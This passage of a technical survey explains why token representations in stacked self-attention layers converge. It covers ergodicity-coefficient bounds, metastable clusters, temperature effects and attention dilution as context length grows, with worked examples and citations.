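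The coefficient works here because it limits what a layer can do to any set of values, including those the previous layer produced. The bounds therefore multiply:

κ(A⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾) ≤ κ(A⁽ᴸ⁾) ⋯ κ(A⁽²⁾) κ(A⁽¹⁾) ≤ (1 − Nε)^L.

As Rola points out, a stack of distinct attention layers requires this property, and λ₂ lacks it. The product of the coefficients can still greatly underestimate the mixing, because two consecutive layers may mix well together even when each has κ close to 1.

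John Hajnal's 1958 theorem deals with such cases by grouping layers into blocks. Chestnut and Lladser state it by dividing the sequence of matrices into consecutive blocks and computing 1 − κ for the product of each block. The rows of long products become identical, whatever layer the product starts from, exactly when some choice of blocks makes the sum of these numbers infinite. Under premise 2, every layer can be its own block, since each adds at least Nε to the sum.

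Mathematicians call this property weak ergodicity, which De Pasquale and colleagues trace to Andrey Kolmogorov in 1931. In 1937, Doeblin stated a similar criterion without proof, using the sum of column minima in place of 1 − κ. His report went unnoticed for almost two decades. Eugene Seneta proposed a reconstruction of the proof in 1973, and Chestnut and Lladser supplied a more elementary proof.

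### Which vector the tokens agree on

A vanishing diameter means that the differences between tokens shrink to zero, but their common value could in principle keep moving. Chestnut and Lladser give the example of a random walk that alternates between two different matrices, each with identical rows. The walker's distribution is then the same for every starting point, but it switches back and forth forever.

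This cannot happen to tokens, because layers multiply in the opposite order. Each new layer averages the outputs of the layer before it, so the largest value in a coordinate never rises and the smallest never falls. Both therefore converge, and they converge to the same limit because the gap between them shrinks to zero. After L layers, each coordinate of every token differs from its limit by at most (1 − Nε)^L times the starting diameter.

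When the attention matrix A is the same at every layer, the common limit is the weighted mean Σ_i π_i x_i of the starting vectors. Here π is the stationary distribution of A, the list of nonnegative weights that sum to one and satisfy Σ_i π_i A_ij = π_j for every j. Each layer preserves this weighted mean, and at consensus the mean equals the vector that all tokens share. Hou and Tang prove the corresponding statement for their continuous model.

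If the three tokens kept their first-layer weights at every layer, π would be (5/18, 5/18, 8/18), and the tokens would converge to (13/18, 13/18), or about (0.7222, 0.7222). Attention recomputes its weights at each layer, so the tokens converge to a point near (0.7172, 0.7172) instead.

When the attention matrices change from layer to layer, generally no single weighted mean of the token vectors stays the same through every layer. *Dobrushin ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones, and beyond* (Gaubert and Qu, 2013) shows that the limit is still a weighted mean of the starting vectors, but its weights depend on the whole sequence of matrices. In attention, those matrices depend on the starting vectors, so we cannot use the formula to find the limit in advance.

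The first layer narrows down the final weights because later layers can only average its outputs. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of the rows of the first attention matrix, so a starting token's share of the limit lies between the smallest and largest weights it receives in the first layer. For token 3, these are 2/5 and 1/2, and its actual share is about 43%. Under premise 2, every starting token contributes at least ε.

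### Continuous depth

In one coordinate, the equation of Hou and Tang's continuous model, with time t as depth, reads

dz_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij z_j − z_i = Σ_j A_ij (z_j − z_i).

Let M now stand for the largest value, m for the smallest, and D = M − m for the diameter. A token at the maximum gives weight at least ε to a token at the minimum, and no other value exceeds M. Its weighted average is therefore at most εm + (1 − ε)M, so M falls at a rate of at least εD. By the same reasoning m rises at a rate of at least εD. Together these give dD/dt ≤ −2εD, and hence

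D(t) ≤ e^(−2εt) D(0).

The token with the maximum value may change over time, but M still has a derivative at almost every moment, which is enough for the proof. Hou and Tang then use the squeezing argument given above for discrete layers to show that the tokens converge to a fixed vector.

This bound weakens quickly as tokens are added. With ε = e^(−Δ)/N, its rate is 2e^(−Δ)/N. The reason is that the estimate counts only one token's pull at each end of the range. Keeping the pull of all N tokens gives a stronger bound, which Hou and Tang do not state but which follows from the same assumptions. If token i is at the maximum and token k at the minimum, then

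dM/dt = −Σ_j A_ij (M − z_j) ≤ −ε Σ_j (M − z_j),

dm/dt = Σ_j A_kj (z_j − m) ≥ ε Σ_j (z_j − m).

Subtract the second line from the first. Token j contributes (M − z_j) + (z_j − m), which equals M − m wherever z_j lies in the range. The N contributions add up to N(M − m), so dD/dt ≤ −NεD and

D(t) ≤ e^(−Nεt) D(0).

The two bounds are equal for two tokens. For more tokens, the second is tighter, and its rate Nε = e^(−Δ) does not fall as N grows if the score spread Δ stays fixed. With N = 1,000 and Δ = 2, the first bound guarantees that the diameter halves within about 2,560 units of time, and the second within 5.1.

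A formula in Gaubert and Qu confirms the result. For a fixed matrix, they prove that the best rate valid for all starting values is the minimum, over pairs of tokens i and k, of

A_ik + A_ki + Σ_{j ≠ i, k} min(A_ij, A_kj).

If every weight is at least ε, the first two terms contribute at least 2ε and the sum at least (N − 2)ε, for a total of at least Nε. The constant Nε cannot be improved in general, because under uniform attention ε = 1/N, every token drifts towards the plain mean, and the diameter shrinks exactly as e^(−t). The weaker bound gives only e^(−2t/N) in this case. The formula also extends to matrices that vary continuously with time.

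The discrete bound approaches the continuous one as the step size shrinks. A layer that moves each token only a fraction h of the way to its average has κ at most 1 − hNε. Covering a total time t takes t/h such layers, and (1 − hNε)^(t/h) approaches e^(−Nεt) as h goes to zero.

### Small κ means nearly rank one

The diameter describes the tokens. We can also ask what the whole stack of layers looks like as a single matrix P = A⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ A⁽¹⁾. It has rank one exactly when its rows are identical. A theorem of Biccari and colleagues measures how close P is to that state. Let v be the mean of the rows of P. Then

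κ(P) ≤ max over i of Σ_j |P_ij − v_j| ≤ 2 · (N − 1)/N · κ(P).

The middle quantity is the distance from P to the rank-one matrix whose rows all equal v. This distance always lies between κ and 2κ, so it is small exactly when κ is small.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Any two rows differ by at most 2κ in total absolute difference. Row i minus the mean row is the average of its differences from all N rows. The difference between row i and itself is zero, which gives the factor (N − 1)/N. In the other direction, if every row is within distance r of v, any two rows are within 2r of each other, so κ is at most r.

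The mean row of the first attention matrix in the three-token example is about (0.283, 0.283, 0.433). The row furthest from it is 0.233 away, which is between κ = 0.2 and the upper limit of 0.267.

A small κ does not determine how the weights in the common row are distributed. Biccari and colleagues give two extreme cases with κ = 0, and in both the tokens reach consensus after one layer. When every token spreads its weight evenly over all tokens, the consensus is the plain mean. When every token gives all its weight to token 1, the consensus is token 1's vector.

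### One shared column is enough

In the second of those cases almost every weight is zero, so full support cannot be necessary for consensus. Suppose only that some token c receives weight at least s > 0 from every token, including itself. Any two rows then overlap by at least s in column c, and

κ(A) ≤ 1 − s.

Gaubert and Qu call such a token a Doeblin state. The bounds multiply over layers as before, so after L layers the diameter is at most (1 − s)^L times its starting value. The shared token can differ from layer to layer.

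This condition can give a much stronger guarantee than the smallest weight does. Suppose a layer has 1,000 tokens and a smallest weight of one in a million, but every token gives at least 30% of its attention to the first token. The uniform bound gives κ ≤ 0.999, while the shared column gives κ ≤ 0.7. Twenty such layers shrink the diameter to less than a thousandth of its starting size. An attention sink can therefore speed up convergence in the pure averaging model if every token attends to it strongly.

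Unlike full support, a shared column does not guarantee that every token's starting vector contributes to the limit. If the first token gives all its weight to itself, it never changes, and all the others converge to its starting vector. Under premise 2, every starting vector would have a share of at least ε in the limit.

The value of s can also vary from layer to layer. Chestnut and Lladser cite a sufficient condition known as Markov's theorem. The rows of the product become identical if the largest column minimum of each matrix, added up over all the matrices, gives an infinite sum.

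Tokens can converge even without a shared column. Chestnut and Lladser use a matrix with rows (0.3, 0, 0.7), (0, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0), which has a zero in every column. The table compares it with the first attention matrix of the three-token example. Each entry in the table is a guaranteed amount of common weight, and one layer multiplies the diameter by at most one minus that amount.

| Measure of common weight | Three-token example | Matrix with a zero in every column |
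|---|---|---|
| N times the smallest weight | 0.6 | 0 |
| Largest column minimum | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum of column minima (Doeblin) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Smallest overlap of two rows, 1 − κ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Only the pairwise comparison shows any contraction in the second matrix, because every two rows give weight to a common token but no token receives weight from all three. Applying the matrix twice fills in the zeros. The column minima of its square are 0.08, 0.14 and 0.09, and κ falls from 0.9 to 0.69. Some other patterns of zeros never fill in, however many layers follow, and whether they prevent consensus depends on the graph formed by the nonzero weights.

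## How fast is the convergence, and what does temperature change?

One layer of softmax averaging multiplies the diameter by at most 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the score spread. Halving the diameter therefore takes at most ln 2 / (−ln(1 − e^(−Δ))) layers, or roughly 0.7e^Δ when Δ is large. This bound is about 1.5 layers at Δ = 1, 100 at Δ = 5 and 15,000 at Δ = 10. Because Δ = 2B²/τ, halving the temperature τ doubles the spread and squares e^Δ.

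These figures are guarantees, and the tokens often converge much faster. The guarantees assume an unfavourable arrangement of tokens at every layer and a Δ fixed at its starting value, although the scores become more equal as the tokens approach each other.

### Similar tokens mix faster

We can calculate the effect of this feedback when the query and key matrices are the identity. Let D be the largest distance between any two token vectors. For two tokens i and k, let S be the set of tokens that get more weight from i than from k. If i gives S a total weight of p and k gives S a total weight of q, then half the L1 distance between their rows of the attention matrix is p − q.

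The ratio of the odds p/(1 − p) to the odds q/(1 − q) is at most the largest value of

A_ij A_kl / (A_kj A_il) = exp((x_i − x_k) · (x_j − x_l)/τ).

Neither difference vector is longer than D, so this is at most exp(D²/τ). Under that limit, p − q is largest when q = 1 − p, which gives

κ(A) ≤ tanh(D²/(4τ)).

The coefficient κ limits the spread of the tokens in every direction, so the new largest distance D′ satisfies

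D′ ≤ D · tanh(D²/(4τ)) ≤ D³/(4τ).

In D³, two factors of D come from the attention weights, which differ less between rows when tokens are alike, and the third comes from the vectors being averaged.

When half the tokens start at u and the other half at −u, the first inequality is an equality at every layer. No other arrangement of token vectors with length at most B = |u| takes longer to halve the largest distance between tokens. The table compares this slowest case with the guarantee for B = 1.

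| Score spread Δ | Temperature τ | Layers guaranteed to be enough, with Δ held fixed | Layers in the slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 103 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 15,267 | about 625 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 336 million | about 6.4 million |

At τ = 0.4, the first layer closes only 1.3% of the gap between the two groups. The remaining gap is 51% after 11 layers, 6% after 13, 0.06% after 14, and a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 15. Nearly all the layers pass before the groups are close enough for the attention weights between them to be substantial.

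The three-token example starts past that stage. By the formula above, its third layer must shrink the largest distance at least 800,000-fold.

Pendharkar (2026), in *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention*, describes the same feedback through the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly each row spreads its weight. The model treats depth as continuous and keeps every token at length 1. Pendharkar proves that entropy never falls if all pairs of tokens have the same cosine and each query–key matrix is a multiple of the identity. A token's score with itself stays fixed while its scores with the others rise, so the row evens out. The entropy climbs towards ln N, its value when every weight is 1/N.

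### The doubly exponential rate

Dong and colleagues proved a cubic step of this kind for attention with learned queries, keys and values. Their residual is X minus the nearest matrix with identical rows. They measure its size r as the square root of the product of its largest absolute column sum and its largest absolute row sum. This measure is not a true norm, because it can violate the triangle inequality.

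Let C be a constant that bounds the size of the query–key matrix times the size of the value matrix in every layer. For one head per layer, their step is

r′ ≤ (4C/τ) · r³,

and applying it over L layers gives

r_L ≤ (4C/τ)^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L).

The bound is easier to read in terms of the rescaled residual ρ = r · √(4C/τ), because ρ after each layer is at most the cube of its value before that layer. If ρ starts at 0.9, the bound is 0.06 after three layers, 0.0002 after four and 8 × 10⁻¹² after five. This convergence is called doubly exponential because the exponent, 3^L, itself grows exponentially with the depth L. With H heads per layer, 4CH/τ replaces 4C/τ.

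If ρ starts above 1, the bound grows with depth and does not guarantee convergence. The theorem therefore excludes many ordinary inputs. For example, a residual with 128 tokens, 768 features and every entry equal to 1 or −1 has size r of about 314. At τ = 8, the theorem then requires C to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic.

The proof also needs the relevant score differences to be small, a condition that the theorem does not state. It replaces e^x with the upper bound 1 + 2x, which is valid only for x between 0 and about 1.26. The tanh bound for pure averaging needs no such restriction, and it gives doubly exponential convergence as soon as D is below 2√τ. Vectors of length at most 1 meet this condition from the first layer whenever τ is above 1.

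Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of layer width in practice. They trained a single layer to trace two circular arcs, each from a different starting point, and then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without a residual connection or feed-forward network, the two predicted paths converged. The convergence slowed as they widened the layer from 32 to 128 features, and at 128 it was hardly visible. They attribute this to the larger value of C in wider layers.

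The doubly exponential rate also requires each layer to replace a token entirely by its average. If a layer moves each token only a fraction h of the way to its average, the tokens keep a fraction 1 − h of their differences even when attention is uniform. With h = 0.1, ten layers leave at least about 35% of the original diameter. For the same reason, continuous-depth models converge at an ordinary exponential rate at best.

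### Making the columns sum to one as well

Some attention variants replace softmax with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix until each row and column sums to one. Each averaging step with this doubly stochastic matrix preserves the unweighted mean of the tokens, so if the tokens converge to a single point, it must be that mean.

A doubly stochastic attention matrix is still row-stochastic, so a uniform lower bound on its weights still forces consensus. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, also derive a cubic step for this case. They measure the residual in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. They approximate the Sinkhorn algorithm to first order around scores of zero, so their result applies only when the scores are very small.

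They also compared softmax and Sinkhorn attention in trained transformers. For each sample, they took one head's attention matrix from each of several layers of a model, multiplied these matrices, and measured how far the product was from rank one. Over the first eight layers, the Sinkhorn product stayed further from rank one than the softmax product in 98.6% of samples for a news classifier, 78.8% for a model that told cats from dogs, and 65.5% for one that read handwritten digits.

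Sinkhorn attention's advantage over softmax mostly disappeared in the token vectors. With residual connections, it clearly kept tokens more distinct only in the news classifier. The two methods also performed alike on products of random, independent matrices, so normalizing the columns does not slow collapse by itself. Lapenna and colleagues suggest that correlations between a trained model's layers explain the difference, but they leave the mechanism open. Attention sinks may be one factor. When each column sums to one, tokens cannot all put a large weight on the same sink, which rules out the fast convergence that this can produce.

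### Groups that barely exchange weight

At low temperature, tokens can form tight groups long before the whole set converges. Suppose all tokens in one group have the value a, all tokens in another have the value b, and each token puts a share δ of its attention weight on the other group. After one layer, the values are (1 − δ)a + δb and (1 − δ)b + δa, so the gap between them shrinks from a − b to (1 − 2δ)(a − b).

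At δ = 0.001, 82.5% of the gap remains after 96 layers, and halving the gap takes 346 layers if δ stays the same. Two groups of equal size reach this δ when scores within a group exceed scores across groups by about 6.9. Every weight is positive and the tokens will eventually converge, but a network of ordinary depth has far too few layers for that to happen. If δ were exactly zero, the gap would never close.

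Hou and Tang prove a bound for any number of groups in their continuous-depth model. They compare the real tokens with an idealized copy in which all weight between groups is deleted and each row rescaled to sum to one. Let S be the largest sum of absolute feature values for any starting token. If no token ever sends more than a share δ outside its group, the real and idealized vectors differ by at most

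2δtS

at time t, where the difference is again a sum of absolute values over features.

For groups at 1 and −1 with δ = 0.001 and t = 96, the bound on each token's displacement from its isolated position is 0.192. The actual displacement is close to this, at 1 − e^(−0.192), or about 0.175. By t = 1/δ, the bound reaches 2S and is uninformative, because no two vectors in the convex hull can differ by more than that. The result therefore describes a delay in the collapse and is compatible with eventual consensus.

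This delay still depends on δ staying small while the groups drift towards each other. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that it can stay small for a very long time. Their tokens have length 1 and move continuously over the surface of a sphere towards their attention-weighted averages. At the start, each token lies in one of several small caps, meaning that its cosine with the cap's centre is at least 1 − η for some small η. Let α be the largest cosine between points of different caps after each cap is enlarged to twice its height. If the caps are far enough apart for the given temperature, no token leaves its enlarged cap before time

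T₂ ≥ (η/N) · e^((1 − α)/τ).

The theorem also gives an earlier time T₁ by which the tokens within each cap have become exponentially close. Between T₁ and T₂, the tokens look like a few separate points. This state is called metastable because it lasts very long but not forever.

For ten tokens in two caps with perpendicular centres and η = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the groups stay apart until at least time 199 when τ = 0.05. Halving τ to 0.025 raises this lower bound to about 39 million.

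Geshkovski and colleagues simulated five tokens on a circle with τ = 0.25 and saw two groups form by about time 9. These groups lasted until about time 356, or roughly 3,560 steps at their step size. Once the groups were close, they merged quickly. The theorem does not cover most random starting positions of many tokens on a circle, but earlier simulations showed long-lived groups from such positions too.

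Earlier proofs cited by Geshkovski and colleagues show that these groups eventually merge. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement converges to a single point at any positive temperature. Convergence is exponential if all tokens start within one open hemisphere, but the rate constant becomes exponentially small as the temperature falls. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves exponential convergence to one point, with explicit rates, when a smooth distribution replaces the finite set of tokens. The result requires conditions on the model's parameters and the starting distribution.

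Geshkovski and colleagues explain the long pauses with an energy function that rises as tokens align and is largest at consensus. The tokens always move in a direction that increases the energy, but its gradient is nearly zero when the groups are tight and well separated. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes the gradient there as exponentially small in 1/τ, which makes the waiting time exponentially long. With time suitably rescaled, the energy stays flat for long stretches and jumps whenever two groups merge.

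The early phase need not produce separate points. Alcalde and Riedl (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, study a limit with very many tokens. They prove that the token distribution first approaches a projection of the starting distribution, which the query, key and value matrices determine. Their bound on the distance to this projection scales like

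√(τ ln(1 + 1/τ)) · e^(Ct) + e^(−ct)

for positive constants C and c. The second term shrinks with time while the first grows, so the result is useful for times of order ln(1/τ). Alcalde and Riedl argue that this early phase matters most for networks of practical depth.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, examine a discrete model in which the number of features equals the number of tokens N. Each layer moves a token 30% of the way to its average, excludes the token itself from that average, and restores its length to √N. Let g be the smallest amount by which the cosine within a group exceeds the cosine with any other group, and let b be a sharpness parameter that multiplies the usual scores. For small groups, they estimate a lifetime of about

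exp(b√N · g) / (0.3N)

layers. With b = g = 1, that is roughly 100,000 layers for N = 256 and 3 × 10¹¹ for N = 1,024. Their simulations of tokens that start in identical pairs, with N between 512 and 2,048, match the predicted dependence on b√N · g.

The lifetime grows so quickly because the score spread in this model grows with √N. Any finite set of tokens can still merge if the number of layers goes to infinity. If N goes to infinity first, the weight between groups vanishes and the groups last forever.

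Gao and colleagues also started from random vectors, with no built-in groups. At low sharpness (high temperature), the tokens came close to consensus. At higher sharpness, one large group formed beside many small ones, and at the highest sharpness only small groups remained. Convergence can therefore be slow even when the tokens do not start in groups.

They then added random noise to tokens that already formed one large group. The tokens came back together when the noise or the sharpness was low, but broke into many small groups when both were higher. Results for five noise levels at N = 4,096 fell on a single curve when plotted against the sharpness times the square of the noise. The tanh bound depends on the same combination, squared distance divided by temperature.

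### Does a higher temperature always speed up collapse?

Hou and Tang conclude from the lower bound e^(−2B²/τ)/N on the attention weights that a larger temperature τ strengthens the pressure towards consensus. Raising τ improves the guaranteed rate of convergence, but it does not necessarily improve the actual rate, because a lower bound on the weights gives little information about how similar the rows of weights are.

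Their experiment is consistent with the claim. They generated random graphs with several blocks of nodes, gave each block its own mean feature vector plus Gaussian noise, and applied dense attention to all pairs of nodes. As they raised the temperature τ, the distance between blocks collapsed and the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, fell. But these inputs start in groups, which is the case where low temperature should preserve differences, so the experiment does not test whether low temperature slows collapse for other inputs.

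A two-token example shows that it can do the opposite. The tokens have a single feature, with values 1 and 2, and the query and key matrices are the identity. The first token gives the second a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)), and the second gives itself a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−2/τ)). One layer produces the following values.

| Temperature τ | New value of token 1 | New value of token 2 | Remaining gap |
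|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.525 | 1.550 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1.731 | 1.881 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 1.99995 | 2.00000 | 0.000045 |

Lowering the temperature from 10 to 1 slows convergence, but lowering it further to 0.1 makes it far faster. The first layer shrinks the gap least near τ = 0.95. At high temperature both tokens take nearly the plain mean, and at low temperature both take nearly the value of token 2, which has the highest score in both rows, so in either case the rows of attention weights are almost identical. The guarantee doesn't predict the fast convergence at τ = 0.1 because it uses only the smallest weight, which is close to zero at that temperature.

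The outcome at low temperature depends on which tokens each token scores highest. If every token scores the same one highest, lowering the temperature far enough brings them all close to that token's vector in a single layer. If tokens in different groups score their own group highest, lowering the temperature isolates the groups. With identity query and key matrices and distinct vectors of equal length, every token scores itself highest, so each token barely moves when the temperature τ is very small.

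Pendharkar's formulas show this last case clearly. Suppose there is one head, the query–key and value matrices are the identity, and all tokens start perpendicular to one another. The common cosine between them then grows at an initial rate of

2/(e^(1/τ) + N − 1).

For 100 tokens, this is 0.020 at τ = 1, 0.008 at τ = 0.2 and 0.00009 at τ = 0.1. Near consensus, however, the difference between the cosine and 1 decays like e^(−2t) at any temperature. Temperature therefore mainly changes how long the tokens take to get close.

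Randomness can make the effect of temperature less regular. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a stochastic model, two tokens can cluster in every dimension at high and low temperatures, but only in some dimensions at intermediate temperatures.

At high temperatures, Hou and Tang's conclusion holds for pure averaging. The bound D′ ≤ D³/(4τ) tends to zero as τ grows, so a high enough temperature brings any fixed set of tokens as close together as desired in one layer.

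## What changes as the number of tokens grows?

If the score spread Δ stays fixed as the number of tokens N grows, every attention weight lies between e^(−Δ)/N and e^Δ/N. The upper bound tends to zero, so no token can keep a fixed share of another token's attention.

If one token's score is 10 above each of the others in its row, its exponential is about 22,000 times as large as each of theirs. Among N tokens, its weight is e^10/(e^10 + N − 1). This is about 0.96 for 1,000 tokens but about 0.02 for a million, because the small exponentials then add up to far more than the large one.

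If the other N − 1 tokens have equal scores, a token needs a score ln(N − 1) higher than theirs to hold half of the attention weight. This lead is 6.9 among 1,000 tokens and 13.8 among a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* derives the same logarithmic growth in the required lead when a fixed number of tokens share the top score.

*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the scores stay bounded, each weight still lies between two constants divided by N when the exponential in softmax is replaced with any smooth positive function that does not depend on N. The result does not cover functions that can reach exactly zero, as in sparse attention, or functions that change with N.

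*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* demonstrates dilution in a small network trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The network concentrated its attention on the right item at those sizes, but its attention weights became more uniform as the sets grew. Setting the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring item, but this can lower accuracy because the wrong item sometimes scores highest on larger sets.

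The same paper reports score spreads for Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the spread averaged 5.7 across heads. At that length, a head with that spread can give no token more than about 7% of a row's weight. The largest spread in the model was 14.8, which would let a token hold half of the weight among as many as 2.6 million others. Heads in one model can therefore have very different token counts at which dilution must affect them.

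### Dilution does not weaken averaging

The convergence guarantee does not weaken as the number of tokens N grows. The smallest weight ε shrinks as 1/N, but the guarantee depends on the product Nε, which never falls below e^(−Δ).

The actual contraction depends on how the scores are arranged. The table compares two arrangements with Δ = 10. In the first, each token scores itself 10 above every other token. In the second, the tokens form two equal groups, and each token scores every token in its own group 10 above every token in the other.

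| Tokens N | Largest weight, each token favours itself | Diameter left after one layer | Largest weight, two groups | Gap between groups left after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 95.7% | 0.002 | 99.991% |
| 10,000 | 0.688 | 68.8% | 0.0002 | 99.991% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 2.2% | 0.000002 | 99.991% |

In the first arrangement, tokens mix much faster when the input is longer, because each token loses the weight that kept it distinct from the others. In the second, the individual weights shrink, but each group's combined weight and the contraction stay the same.

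Untrained attention layers behave more like the first arrangement. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) studies the singular values of the attention matrix when the tokens are perpendicular with length 1 and the query and key matrices are random. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. As N grows, the largest singular value tends to 1 and the second shrinks like 2σ/√N, where σ depends only on the variance of the random weights. The matrix is then close to the uniform average, so a single layer makes the tokens nearly identical.

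Nait Saada and colleagues call this rank collapse in width, where width means context length, to distinguish it from the collapse that repeated layers produce. They remove the collapse in width from their model by subtracting 1/N from every weight. Each row then sums to zero, so the layer no longer averages. Their theorem requires at least as many features as tokens and applies only before training. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) draws the same distinction between depth and width. It analyses a simplified diagonal score matrix, which resembles the first arrangement in the table.

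### Scaling the scores with the context

A common remedy for dilution is to multiply the raw scores by a factor β = 1/τ that grows with N. If β = γ ln N for a constant γ, a raw score s contributes exp(βs) = N^(γs) to the row sum. A token's lead in scaled score then grows as fast as the logarithm of the number of its competitors.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, work out what γ should be in a simple model. Each layer first rescales the tokens to length 1. The query, key and value matrices are the identity, and every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ, between 0 and 1. A token's raw score is therefore 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. The token's own term in its row sum is N^γ, and the other terms add up to about N^(1+γρ). The two are equal when γ = 1/(1 − ρ).

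Their theorem gives the cosine between two tokens after one layer, in the limit of large N:

- 1 if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), so all tokens point in the same direction;
- 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ) if γ equals 1/(1 − ρ), so they move closer but stay distinct;
- ρ if γ is above 1/(1 − ρ), so attention leaves them where they were.

For ρ = 0.5, the critical value is γ = 2. At γ = 1, a token gives itself a weight of 0.03 among 1,000 tokens and 0.001 among a million. At γ = 3, those weights are 0.97 and 0.999. At γ = 2, the weight is about one half at both lengths, and the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The threshold is equivalent to the earlier condition that the token's lead, β(1 − ρ), must reach ln N.

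Adding a residual connection does not change the threshold, but tokens no longer merge in one layer below it. Chen and colleagues also find that gradients passing back through attention vanish below the threshold but not above it.

N tokens can all have exactly the same cosine with one another only if each has roughly N features. A second theorem instead allows cosines between ρ₁ and ρ₂. Tokens then draw closer if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ₁), and attention tends to the identity if γ is above 1/(1 − ρ₂). Between these values, attention can select a small set of relevant tokens. For example, suppose each of a million tokens has cosine 0.8 with 1,000 others and is perpendicular to the rest. At γ = 1, about 97% of each token's attention goes to the 1,000 similar tokens.

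The convergence proof still applies at any fixed N. But the score spread now grows like ln N, so the guaranteed contraction e^(−Δ) falls like a power of N. For ρ = 0.5 and γ = 3, one averaging step closes 3% of the gap between tokens when N is 1,000, and 0.1% when N is a million.

Chen and colleagues present their theorem as support for four methods already in use. Qwen's scaling, SSMax and SWAN-GPT multiply scores by a factor of order ln N. YaRN uses (ln N)², which grows faster than γ ln N for any constant γ, so in their model it would eventually turn attention into the identity. The theorem therefore does not explain why YaRN works.

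### Why different models give different laws

Chen and colleagues contrast their result with work by Giorlandino and Goldt, who treat the raw scores as correlated Gaussian random variables and find a critical β of order √(ln N). The two laws differ because of the gaps between the highest scores.

In the equal-cosine model, a token's score with itself exceeds its score with every other token by 1 − ρ, regardless of N. Because this gap is fixed, β × gap can grow only through β, which must therefore grow like ln N. Among N independent Gaussian scores with variance 1, the largest is near √(2 ln N), so the gap between it and a typical score grows with N. The next-largest scores are only about 1/√(2 ln N) below it. Multiplying by a β of order √(ln N) turns these small gaps into differences of order 1, and if β grows any faster, the top token gets nearly all of the weight.

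Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this comparison into a general rule. For one row of raw scores, let c(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the maximum, including the top token itself. The critical factor is

β* = the largest value of ln c(t) / t over all t > 0.

As N grows, the difference between the two largest weights tends to zero if β/β* tends to zero, and the top token's weight tends to one if β/β* tends to infinity. This holds for any scores, random or not, as long as there is no exact tie for the highest.

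Half of the proof follows directly from the definition of β*, which ensures that c(t) is never more than e^(β*t). Substituting this bound into the row sum shows that the top token's weight is at least 1 − β*/β whenever β exceeds β*. At β = 10β*, for example, that token has at least 90% of the weight.

In the example with a lead of 10, c(t) jumps from 1 to N at t = 10, so the critical factor is β* = (ln N)/10. This is 0.69 for 1,000 tokens and 1.38 for a million. Unscaled scores have β = 1, which is above the critical factor for 1,000 tokens but below it for a million.

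Hayase and Karakida then compared the rule with trained models, using the exponent ξ in β ∝ (ln N)^ξ. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a training window of 8,192 tokens, on longer texts. Its predictions were best with ξ near 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and near 2 at 32,768. Estimates of ξ from its attention scores alone were about 2.3 and 1.75. They also trained a small GPT model with 124 million parameters and a separate learned factor for each position up to 1,024. For this model, ξ was between 0.35 and 0.46 when estimated from the learned factors, and between 0.52 and 0.69 when estimated from the attention scores.

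In both comparisons, ξ is on the same side of 1, so ln N is not a universal law. The exact exponents are less certain, because logarithms change little over these lengths. At 32,768 tokens, ξ = 1 multiplies Qwen's scores by 1.15 and ξ = 2 by 1.33. The rule takes the scores as given, so no one can use it to find the right factor before measuring them.

Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtain a third kind of law in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* by fixing the number of features d. They draw the keys at random from a sphere and consider one fixed query. As N grows, more keys lie near the query, so the gap between the best match and the next-best keys shrinks. Softmax gives comparable weight to keys within a distance of about 1/√β of the best match. On a sphere with d − 1 dimensions, about N · β^(−(d−1)/2) keys fall in that region. Setting this number to 1 gives a critical β of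 order N^(2/(d−1)).

Below that scale, the weight spreads over more and more keys as N grows. At that scale, the few nearest keys share the weight in random proportions, and above it the nearest key gets all the weight. With d = 65, this power of N grows by only 24% between 1,000 and a million tokens, although any positive power of N eventually outgrows a logarithm.

| Scores near the maximum | Critical β |
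|---|---|
| All competitors at a fixed gap g | (ln N)/g |
| Independent Gaussian scores with variance 1 | of order √(ln N) |
| All competitors at a gap of 1/ln N | (ln N)² |
| Random keys on a sphere, d fixed | of order N^(2/(d−1)) |

Bruno and colleagues interpret the competing laws as consequences of different score geometries, not as a contradiction. The laws also hold in different limits. The ln N theorem needs the number of features to grow with the context, because infinitely many tokens cannot keep a fixed distance from one another on a sphere of fixed dimension.

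### Sharp attention can merge tokens too

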